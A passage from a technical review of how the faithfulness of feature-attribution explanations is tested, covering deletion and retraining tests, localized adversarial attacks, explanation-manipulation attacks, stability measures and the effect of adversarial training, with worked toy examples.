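Their remedy changes the model's training instead of the test. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but 50 to 95 per cent of the words hidden at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with hidden words rose by as much as 22.9 points. The method of hiding words had made a difference of more than 10 points in some comparisons, but after this training it made almost none.

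Explanation scores often got worse when models were trained on incomplete texts. Sufficiency, one of their measures, is the confidence lost when the model sees only the selected words, averaged over several lengths. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, random search found selections that scored −1.5 points for ordinary models, meaning the models were slightly more confident than with the full text. For the models trained on incomplete texts, the best selections it found scored 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find some subset of words that sends a model's confidence to 1 or 0. That also fits the one-word questions that were enough for Feng and colleagues' models to keep their original answers. A better score would be a poor reason to prefer the ordinary model, because the score measures how easily a search can exploit the model.

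Unlike ROAR, this approach can test a single explanation of the model people use, provided its developer trained it this way. It cannot help with networks already in service that were trained otherwise. The training also hides words at random, while the test hides the ones an explanation selects. Because of this difference, the training does not help in the artificial problem. Setting random coordinates to zero during training favors no coordinate over another, so the classifier keeps its equal weights, and deleting the 200 largest contributions still flips its answer.

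### Seven methods on breast scans

The choice of replacement matters in medical use too. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven attribution methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and passes information between them through attention. They deleted patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a very dark value, the lowest intensity in the scan or a very bright value, and the fourth excluded it from the attention calculation so that it had no influence. The figures are areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

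| Method | Very dark | Lowest intensity | Very bright | Cut from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With very dark patches, Grad-CAM is barely distinguishable from a random order and HiResCAM is slightly worse than one. Both are clearly better than random when the patches are cut from attention instead. The dark value lay far outside the range of any real scan, and all the areas in the dark-patch column are close to one third, which is what a three-class network would average if its output did not depend on the scan. A few dark patches may therefore have been enough to override the effect of the rest of the scan on the output.

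The switch in first place between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention with gradients, is weaker evidence because the differences are small, their confidence intervals overlap, and the network was right only 57 per cent of the time. Poolpol and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns what a model does, regardless of how well it performs, but they leave open whether the ranking would hold for a stronger model. They recommend removing patches by excluding them from attention, which they consider the most principled method. This avoids unusual intensities, but they describe no training on scans with missing patches, so the network may still be responding to unfamiliar input.

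A definition published the same year would make that training a requirement. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only relative to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and they set two conditions. Under *agreement*, the attribution's scores must predict what the interventions do:

$$\big|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y\big| \le \xi$$

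Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the scores imply. *Validity* requires that the model's training covered the altered inputs. Their language model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition for masked words because it learned by filling in randomly masked words.

Agreement is a better standard than a steep curve, because a map cannot improve its score by finding a more effective attack. In the artificial problem, the exact map correctly predicts a fall of 0.049 for the targeted deletion and 0.0006 for the random one. Validity is harder to judge. Random masking could in principle produce any mask, but there is effectively no chance that it would hide exactly the 200 largest values in a picture, so whoever applies the definition has to say whether deletions chosen by the map count as part of what the model was trained for.

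### Planting the answer in advance

Some tests avoid the problem of judging a deletion by building the answer into the data. Hooker and colleagues did this to check ROAR. Their artificial examples have 16 features, of which only four carry information about the class:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, $\eta$ is a disturbance shared by all the features, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate noise. Hooker and colleagues then evaluated the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, a linear classifier's accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and began removing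 the informative ones. They count this as a success for ROAR.

This is a success only if the goal is to find where the data hold information about the class. The original classifier uses the uninformative features to estimate and subtract the shared disturbance. For example, suppose $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. The second feature contains no information about the class by itself, but the classifier $x_1 - x_2$ is always right, and setting $x_2$ to zero cuts its accuracy to about 53 per cent. An attribution that gave $x_2$ no credit would misdescribe this classifier. In the 16-feature problem, the retrained classifier can instead cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another. So the deletion test without retraining, which supposedly failed, was the one that showed what the original classifier depended on.

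Researchers who plant a feature in the data know that a model could use it, but not whether it does. This uncertainty is greater for a brittle network, which may rely on a faint pattern introduced along with a planted shape rather than on the shape itself.

### Attacks confined to one region

An adversarial attack provides a firmer known answer. If an attacker changes only one part of an image and the network's prediction changes, the altered part must have caused the error. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) used this as a test in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*. They divided each of 112 photographs of their own into regions by colour, then attacked up to ten of the largest regions separately until Inception v3 classified the image as "wolf spider". This produced 608 altered images, often several from the same photograph, so a method could not succeed just by marking the most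 prominent object.

Göpfert and colleagues compared the input gradient, guided backpropagation and LIME. LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a linear model to the network's responses, giving each segment a weight. For each altered image, they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 by the overlap between each method's highest-scoring pixels and the attacked region, measured as intersection divided by union. LIME had an average rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the gradient 2.58. All three found the region better than chance.

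The gradient came last, which surprised them because the attack itself follows gradients. But a gradient shows where a further change would matter, and it need not show where the last change was made. In the artificial problem, for example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so an attack does not change it.

Even an exact map of contributions does not score perfectly. Suppose an attacker lowers a block of 500 coordinates by 1.2 each, moving a typical score from 0.03 to −0.03. The 500 largest contributions to the new answer then include only about 140 (28 per cent) of the attacked coordinates, because many untouched coordinates also support the new answer. Averaging the contributions within each block would almost always identify the attacked block. Göpfert and colleagues recognise that pixels outside the attacked region can contribute to the prediction, and that LIME's segments cannot match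 that region exactly.

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, object that the scoring favours LIME. It works in solid segments, and the attacks fill solid regions, while a gradient map may scatter its pixels around the right place. They averaged the absolute pixel scores within the segments that LIME used, so that every method ranked the same segments. They also let the attacks cover the whole image and measured a "label-flip rate". For each attacked image, they took the three segments that a method ranked highest, added only the parts of the attack in those segments to the clean photograph, and checked whether the answer still changed. These are the percentages of images on which it did, with segments that follow the contours of the picture:

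| Network | LIME | Input gradient | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 | 57.8 | 60.2 | 52.2 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 27.1 | 36.2 | 27.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 22.4 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 28.1 |

LIME still came first, so the scoring cannot have been its only advantage. With rectangular segments its lead mostly vanished, and on ResNet-50 the rates fell to 17.5 per cent for LIME and 15.4 per cent for the gradient. Some of that fall occurred because three of the 16 rectangles cover only 19 per cent of the image, while three of the about 11 segments produced by the contour method cover around 27 per cent. Smoothing the gradients helped on some networks and hurt on others.

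Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explanation methods often fail to find the parts of an input that matter most. The label-flip rates alone cannot support this, because an attack spread over the whole image may need most of its parts to work. If an attacker lowers all 10,000 faint coordinates by 0.06, restoring the attack in any 27 per cent of them only brings the score down from 0.03 to about 0.014, and the answer stays the same. Every method, even a perfect one, would have a label-flip rate near zero on such pictures. Their comparison with a simple baseline, which picks the segments where the attack changed the image most, is more informative. On images, all the methods did at least about as well as the baseline. On a network that detects singing in short excerpts of music, LIME did clearly worse than the baseline. Its top three segments reproduced the error in 32 per cent of excerpts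 where the attack hid singing and 41 per cent where it added singing. The baseline needed only a fraction of the segments LIME did to bring the rate close to 100 per cent.

Their strongest evidence comes from attacks that still worked after being cut down to one, three or five segments. When a single segment was responsible, LIME identified it in fewer than half of the 52 music excerpts, and on images every method missed it most of the time. A random guess among 16 rectangles would be right about 6 per cent of the time, so a method could miss most of them and still beat chance, but that is a poor result when there is only one right answer.

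### From attacked images to ordinary ones

Göpfert and colleagues left for later work the question of whether explanations of attacked images differ systematically from explanations of correctly classified ones. There are reasons to expect that they do. Gorton and Lewis found extra active features in networks given attacked images, which suggests that these images affect the networks' internal processing in unusual ways. A localised attack also puts the cause of the answer in one place, whereas the evidence in an ordinary photograph may be spread out or repeated.

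LIME's success at locating attacks may depend on how easily they are disrupted. An attack is a precise pattern, so hiding the segment that contains it will usually destroy it and restore the original answer, and LIME gives that segment a large weight. By contrast, hiding a dog's ears may change the answer very little if the muzzle is still visible, so LIME could give both a low weight even though the network used both.

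The artificial problem shows a similar contrast when we divide the coordinates into 20 blocks of 500 and hide one block at a time. After the localised attack, hiding the attacked block moves the score from −0.03 back to about +0.03, and hiding any other block has a much smaller effect. In an ordinary picture, a block contributes 0.0015 on average, and the largest of the 20 contributions is typically about 0.006 by chance. The method measures that block's contribution as accurately as it measured the effect of the attack, but a different block will contribute most in the next picture.

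## Whether an explanation should change when the input barely does

Localised attacks test whether an explanation changes when the prediction does. Other attacks change the explanation but not the prediction. The explanation may change because of a fault in the attribution method, or because the network weights features differently in two nearly identical images, in which case a faithful map should change.

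### Redrawing the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that alters its attribution map $I$ the most:

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{same predicted class}$$

The map uses absolute scores, rescaled to add up to 1, and $D$ measures how much it has changed. One version of the attack reduces the attribution of the pixels that ranked highest at the start. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, and a targeted version concentrates attribution in a region the attacker chooses. All three need second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the attacks on a copy of the network that replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation,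 and tested the results on the original network.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, allowing each pixel value to move by up to 8 brightness levels. In one example, a photograph of a trailer truck kept its label while the map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck. Even random noise of this size left fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in that group, but the researchers report that it did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Pixels can swap ranks with their neighbours while the bright area stays put. The attacks were far more effective than random noise, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

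Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the whole map in advance. Given a target map $h^t$, they adjusted the image to minimise

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the attribution method, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. They could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, or a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tried six attribution methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. One of the six methods was guided backpropagation, whose map had hardly changed when Nie and colleagues made a network mistake a panda for a hat. A method can thus miss a change in the answer and still be easy to manipulate.

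### Corners and curvature

The gradient at an input is perpendicular to the level surface through it, meaning the set of inputs with the same score. An attacker who moves along this surface keeps the score fixed, and the gradient turns only as fast as the surface bends. For networks with softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(x, x') \le \beta\, C\; d_g(x, x')$$

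Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, and $d_g$ is the distance along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ sets how closely softplus approximates ReLU. A ReLU network's level surfaces are made of flat pieces that meet at corners, where the curvature is unbounded.

A classifier with two inputs and two linear pieces is enough to show the effect. It answers "yes" when this score is positive:

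$$S(a, b) = \max(3a + b,\; a + 3b) - 4$$

The inputs $x = (1.01, 0.99)$ and $x' = (0.99, 1.01)$ are only 0.028 apart, and both score exactly 0.02. The gradient is $(3, 1)$ at $x$ and $(1, 3)$ at $x'$. The level line through both inputs has a corner between them at $(1.005, 1.005)$.

Ghorbani and colleagues offer a related account, in which a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Their simplest example is $S = q(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum passed through a curved function $q$. An attack of size $\epsilon$ on every pixel changes each gradient score by a proportion of about $\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\, q''/q'$, which can be large when there are many pixels. But the proportion is the same for every pixel, so their rescaled map would not change. The curvature account is correct here because the function's level surfaces are flat. An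 attacker can change the rescaled map only if the pixels' relative weights vary from one input to another.

To counter the manipulation, Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus units and a small $\beta$, around 1, which smooths the corners in the network's function. On manipulated images, this restored the original map. SmoothGrad did the same but needed many passes through the network instead of one. Both methods explain a smoothed function, so they lose some of the original's detail. Because smoothing restores the map, the network's average behavior over a wider area must be similar around the original and manipulated images, which means the attack exploits small-scale variations in the function.

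Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the two maps differ because the network is fragile, and that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs. They therefore do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken.

### Stability relative to the input or the output

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed the first formal measure of stability for explanations of single predictions. As Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, present it, the measure takes the worst case over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same label:

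$$\max_{x'} \frac{\|e_x - e_{x'}\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Here $e_x$ is the explanation at $x$, and a low value means a stable explanation. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) defines max-sensitivity, which drops the denominator and takes the largest change in the explanation within a fixed radius of $x$.

Both measures conflict with faithfulness in the two-piece classifier. Feature $a$ counts three times as much as $b$ at $x$ and a third as much at $x'$, so a map that reports the local weights has to reverse the ranking of the two features. A map that returns $(3, 1)$ for every input is perfectly stable, but its scores do not depend on the classifier. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation always has the best possible max-sensitivity.

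*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition that requires stability only under small variations in unimportant features. This restriction is meant to avoid the conflict, but anyone applying the definition must already know which features are unimportant, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does, and they measure its change against the model's. Relative output stability is

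$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|(e_x - e_{x'})/e_x\big\|_p}{\max\big(\|h(x) - h(x')\|_p,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The numerator is divided feature by feature, $h$ gives the logits, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability. Relative representation stability replaces the change in logits with the proportional change in the network's internal activations. Agarwal and colleagues compared seven methods, including a random control, on records about credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average by the output and representation measures.

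The output version divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, so it can still penalize a faithful map. Two inputs can have the same logits for different reasons, and a map that reflects this scores badly because the denominator is tiny. Adversarial training can also worsen a network's score by making its outputs change less. Comparing internal activations works better, since they can differ when the logits agree.

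### Robustness as a route to faithfulness

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones, because several interpretations can fit the same behaviour and those that fail on new inputs can be ruled out. Their position paper has no stability formula of its own, and they cite Yin and colleagues (2021) for evidence that robustness works well as a criterion.

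One example is a neuron that makes a translation program choose the masculine Spanish word for "doctor". If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Researchers can only tell whether the program infers gender from profession by testing it on sentences that separate the two.

Here a claim about the network has to stay stable, but it can hold even when the feature attribution changes. In the two-piece classifier, "the larger feature counts three times as much as the smaller" is true of every input where the features differ, even though the gradient map reverses between $x$ and $x'$. The constant map would fail this check, because its claim about the weights is false at $x'$. Lee and colleagues also call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an interpretation. Their position is therefore compatible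 with unstable maps and does not support ranking attribution methods by how little their maps change.

### Inputs that the model treats as similar

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual stability measures mix up weaknesses of the attribution method with weaknesses of the network. They count two inputs as similar only if the network gives them similar scores for the predicted class $y$:

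$$\mathcal{S} = \big\{\tilde{x} : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta,\;\; \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho \big\}$$

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|_2\big]$$

$F_y$ is the logit, $g$ is now the attribution method, and the average is over similar inputs. A small image generator, trained separately for each photograph, produces these inputs. Lower values of output similarity-based robustness (OSR) are better.

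Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained networks with deliberately undertrained ones, such as CIFAR-10 networks with 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accuracy. An older sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently on the two kinds of network, while OSR ranked them in the same order. The researchers take this as evidence that OSR evaluates the attribution method rather than the network.

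The methods' order could also stay the same on any network because some methods produce smaller scores than others. OSR does not rescale the maps, so dividing every score in a map by ten also divides its OSR by ten.

Similar logits also don't guarantee similar reasons. The manipulated images of Dombrowski and colleagues barely changed the output, so they would typically count as similar under this definition too, and a faithful map could score lower for changing on them. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, measured by how well summed attributions tracked the effect of removing random sets of features. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

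### Counting failure to react

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, reward change instead. They attack a text classifier until its answer flips, then compare the explanations of the original text $x$ and the altered text $x'$:

$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau(W_x, W_{x'}) + 1}{2}$$

$W_x$ lists the importance of each word or word fragment, and $\tau$ is a rank correlation that can handle lists of different lengths. The distance $d$ is 0 if the order stays the same and 1 if it reverses. The explainer's adversarial sensitivity is the average of $d$ over successful attacks. Manna and Sett reason that when a model's answer changes, the basis for that answer must have changed too, so a faithful explanation has to change. They present this as a necessary but not sufficient test of faithfulness.

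One study tested six explainers on two language models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, news and tweets. The attacks replaced words, altered characters or swapped details such as names and numbers. Average distances were only 0.04 to 0.34 for the plain gradient and 0.54 to 0.86 for LIME. SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, did about as well as LIME.

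Integrated gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.58, about the same as two unrelated rankings would. Ranking the words at random would therefore score higher than the plain gradient on this test.

High distances may also have a trivial cause. If an explainer scores the evidence for whichever class the model chose, then flipping the answer in a two-class task turns every supporting word into an opposing one. The ranking reverses even if the model weighs each word as before. The results are consistent with this explanation, since every explainer except the plain gradient gave lower distances on the news data, which had more than two classes.

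The premise fails for a linear classifier because its gradient is faithful but the same for every input. A faithful explanation can therefore fail a test that Manna and Sett call necessary.

### Three maps of the two-piece classifier

We can score maps of the two-piece classifier on all these criteria because we know its weights. The gradient is the faithful map of those weights, and the constant map is always $(3, 1)$. SmoothGrad, with noise of standard deviation 0.15, gives about $(2.1, 1.9)$ at $x$ and $(1.9, 2.1)$ at $x'$.

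The stability scores below compare $x$ with $x'$ only. For adversarial sensitivity, an attacker can flip the answer by moving $x$ to $(1.00, 0.98)$, where the weights are still $(3, 1)$, or to $(0.98, 1.00)$, where they are $(1, 3)$. The last two rows use infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that a map $\phi$ implies for a random input change $I$ and the actual change in the output $f$. The table reports infidelity at $x'$ when one randomly chosen feature is either lowered by 0.01 or set to zero.

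| Criterion | Better score | Gradient | Constant map | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change relative to input | Low | 100 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Relative output stability, $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.001$ | Low | 2,100 | 0 | 110 |
| Relative representation stability | Low | 2.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| OSR | Low | 2.8 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial sensitivity, same weights | High | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial sensitivity, different weights | High | 1 | 0 | 1 |
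| Infidelity, feature falls by 0.01 | Low | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.00009 |
| Infidelity, feature goes to zero | Low | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.97 |

For the representation score, we assume a hidden layer that contains $a$, $b$ and the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 2b)$. This unit is on at $x$ and off at $x'$, so the score reflects the classifier's switch between pieces and penalises the gradient far less than the output version does. The constant map still scores best on every measure of stability. Adversarial sensitivity separates it from the gradient only if the attack crosses the corner.

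The infidelity rows show that stability can help when a feature is set to zero. The gradient then does no better than the constant map, and SmoothGrad has half their error. For tiny changes, the gradient is exact and smoothing makes the map worse. Setting $b$ to zero lowers the score by 0.99 at $x$ and by 1.05 at $x'$, but the gradient implies drops of 0.99 and 3.03. Because the actual effect is nearly the same at both inputs, two such different maps cannot both be right about it. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation changes much more than the function does around an input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby.

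They also proved that smoothing can lower infidelity under certain conditions, and found that it did so in practice. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, where they multiplied the gradient by the input, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

Sarpong and Commey argue that the real tension is between fidelity at a single point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. So an abrupt change in an attribution map is a reason to distrust it only when the question is about larger changes to the input, such as removing a feature.

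## Whether the clearer maps of robust models are also more faithful

Adversarial training makes gradient maps easier to read, and there are two possible explanations. The gradient may describe a robust network more accurately than a standard one. Or it may be equally accurate for both, and the robust network's map may make more sense to people because that network relies on evidence they recognise, such as an animal's ears.

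A map can become clearer without becoming more faithful. In the problem with 10,000 faint coordinates, adversarial training made the classifier switch to the animal's ears, which made the map clearer, but gradient times input was exact both before and after training.

Neither improvement explains how the original brittle network reached its answers, because adversarial training produces a different classifier, and the clearer map explains that one. In the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.15 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly and an adversarially trained one 56.25 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 19 per cent of the photographs.

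### Evidence that belongs to other images

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, studied a problem in which adversarial training improves the map while the evidence stays the same. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the other nine are zero. Linear classifiers and ordinary networks with one hidden layer all learned to give the first five coordinates equal weight, as in the sum

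$$S(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The gradient of this sum is 1 at all five coordinates, whatever the input. If $x_3 = 1$ and the rest are zero, $x_3$ produces the whole score, but the gradient map highlights the other four coordinates just as strongly, even though they carry evidence only in other inputs. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage.

The leaked values are correct derivatives, since raising $x_1$ would raise the score, but they are a poor guide to what in this input led to the decision. For this sum, gradient times input identifies that exactly, giving 1 to $x_3$ and 0 to everything else.

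Adversarial training removes the leak by making the sum unusable. Shah and colleagues allowed the attacker to move each coordinate by 0.35, which is enough to drag the sum from 1 down to −0.75. A classifier that survives has to ignore small values, for example

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j - 0.35)\big]$$

At the same input, the gradient of this score is 1 for $x_3$ and 0 elsewhere, and the worst attack leaves the score at 0.30. The adversarially trained networks in the experiment gave maps of this kind. Both classifiers answer every clean input correctly from the same coordinate, so the second one's evidence is no closer to what a human would use, but its gradient happens to match what contributed to the score.

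Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can be complete in very wide networks with one hidden layer. They divide each input into blocks, half of which can hold the signal while the other half hold only noise. If the noise is weak enough, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large on every block that could hold the signal and zero on the rest. The theorem leaves open whether training always produces this classifier rather than another with the same margin.

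Each picture in the BlockMNIST dataset stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 above or below a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

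When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients didn't highlight the square pattern either. This control is the best evidence for leakage, because it removed only the variation in the digit's position and kept the pattern and the kind of training the same. Shah and colleagues also checked whether the stray gradients were left over from the random starting weights, and found that they weren't. After training, the gradients were at least ten times larger than before and uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

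The problem persisted with other attribution methods. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and occlusion, which hides small squares and records the change in the score, all marked the useless pattern in ordinary networks but not in adversarially trained ones. The occlusion result is surprising because blanking the whole pattern hardly ever changed an answer, though a score can change a good deal without changing the answer.

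The BlockMNIST results are strong evidence that robust training can make a gradient map more faithful, because we know which half of each image decided the answer for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness within that half, because the two kinds of network may use different strokes of the digit, and the dataset doesn't establish which strokes each one uses.

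### The strongest pixels against the weakest

For real photographs, where the deciding region is unknown, Shah and colleagues adapted the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues. They kept only the fraction $k$ of pixels with the largest gradients, set the rest to zero, and trained a new network on the result. Then they did the same with the $k$ smallest gradients and compared the accuracies:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

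A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the weakest gradients are better for telling the classes apart than those with the strongest.

Ordinary ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when $k$ was under about 40 per cent. Small fully connected networks did no better than random on pictures of clothing but scored above zero on photographs of house numbers. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and their scores were higher when training allowed larger attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the pixels kept, DenseNet121, Inception v3 and VGG11 scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

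Retraining finds where the data hold information about the class, so it tests faithfulness only if the new network learns the same features as the old one, an assumption Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that the test is useless when all features are equally informative. The 10,000 faint coordinates are such a case. The averaging classifier's gradient is uniform, so any ranking of the coordinates is arbitrary and DiffROAR is zero even though the gradient is exact. However, such redundancy cannot produce a clearly negative score, so the results for ordinary ResNets are harder to dismiss.

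A high score for a robust network could also come from the shape of the mask, because the network's strongest gradients follow the edges of objects, so the kept pixels may trace an outline. Filling the gaps with random noise instead of zeros did not change the CIFAR-10 results, but noise does not hide the outline either. The scores at $k = 50$ per cent are less open to this problem, because the two sets of kept pixels are exact complements and their shapes reveal the same information. The adversarially trained networks still scored above zero at that setting.

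DiffROAR rises if the gradient describes the network better, but it also rises if the network comes to rely on the parts of the picture that hold most of the information, so the test cannot separate these two improvements.

### Nine methods on twelve networks

Attribution methods that do not depend on the input gradient can help test whether adversarial training moved a network's evidence onto the object. If it did, their maps should also show the change. Nourelahi and colleagues ran nine methods on 12 ImageNet networks with five architectures, using 2,000 photographs that both the ordinary and the robust network in each pair classified correctly. They left out photographs in which the object filled more than half the frame, because almost any map succeeds on those.

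They measured localisation in two ways. The first checks whether the brightest pixel lies inside the box a person drew around the object. The second draws a box around the bright part of the map and checks whether its intersection with the human-drawn box is more than half of their union. On both measures, the input gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP localised the object significantly more often in adversarially trained networks. The difference was not significant for Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, or methods that hide parts of the image, such as LIME and learned masks.

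This pattern suggests that the location of the evidence changed less than how clearly the gradient shows it. This inference is limited because Grad-CAM and the masking methods are coarse. A network could switch from using an invisible texture in a dog's fur to using the shape of its ears without changing any of their maps. Both measures also test plausibility, because they compare maps with boxes that people have drawn.

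Removal tests gave opposite results. With every family of methods, adversarially trained networks did better on deletion and ordinary networks did better on insertion. Differences in the networks' confidence explain most of this. On these photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 assigned its predicted class an average probability of 0.89, and the adversarially trained one 0.56. If their deletion curves had the same shape and differed only in starting height, the robust network's area would be 0.56/0.89, or 63 per cent, of the ordinary one's. Scaling by that ratio lowers a deletion score of 0.20 to 0.13, which makes the map look much better, and an insertion score of 0.60 to 0.38, which makes it look much worse, even though the ranking of pixels is the same.

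Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. For one photograph of a pay phone, an ordinary and a robust GoogLeNet gave nearly identical CAM maps, yet the robust network's map scored better on deletion and the ordinary network's map scored better on insertion.

The study's two AdvProp ResNet-50s, trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, serve as a control. Their average confidences were 0.90 and 0.91, close to the ordinary network's. Their maps located objects better than the ordinary network's did, but their deletion scores were about the same, so the deletion advantage disappeared along with the confidence gap. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs. Dividing each curve by its starting value would partly correct for the difference.

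### Adding the map to the image

Nielsen and colleagues also found that deletion and insertion contradict each other. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, integrated gradients ranked first of six methods on deletion and last on insertion, and Grad-CAM did the reverse. They proposed EvalAttAI, which removes nothing. It adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image, again and again:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon\, a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

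A map counts as faithful if accuracy falls faster than it does with a map of random noise. Nielsen and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet18 with two robust networks on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images used to diagnose colon, skin and blood cancers. One robust network was trained on images with added random noise at about a third of the image's power. The other was a Bayesian network that passes a mean and a covariance through each layer instead of single values.

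Only the input gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat the random map. No network gave more faithful maps than the others across all methods and datasets, although the Bayesian one did best with the plain gradient. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that robust networks' maps may look more plausible without being more faithful in general.

Neither of their robust networks was adversarially trained, so these results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues. The test also seems to favour gradients, because moving an image repeatedly along the gradient of the loss is very close to the standard adversarial attack, and subtracting the gradient of the class score has a similar effect.

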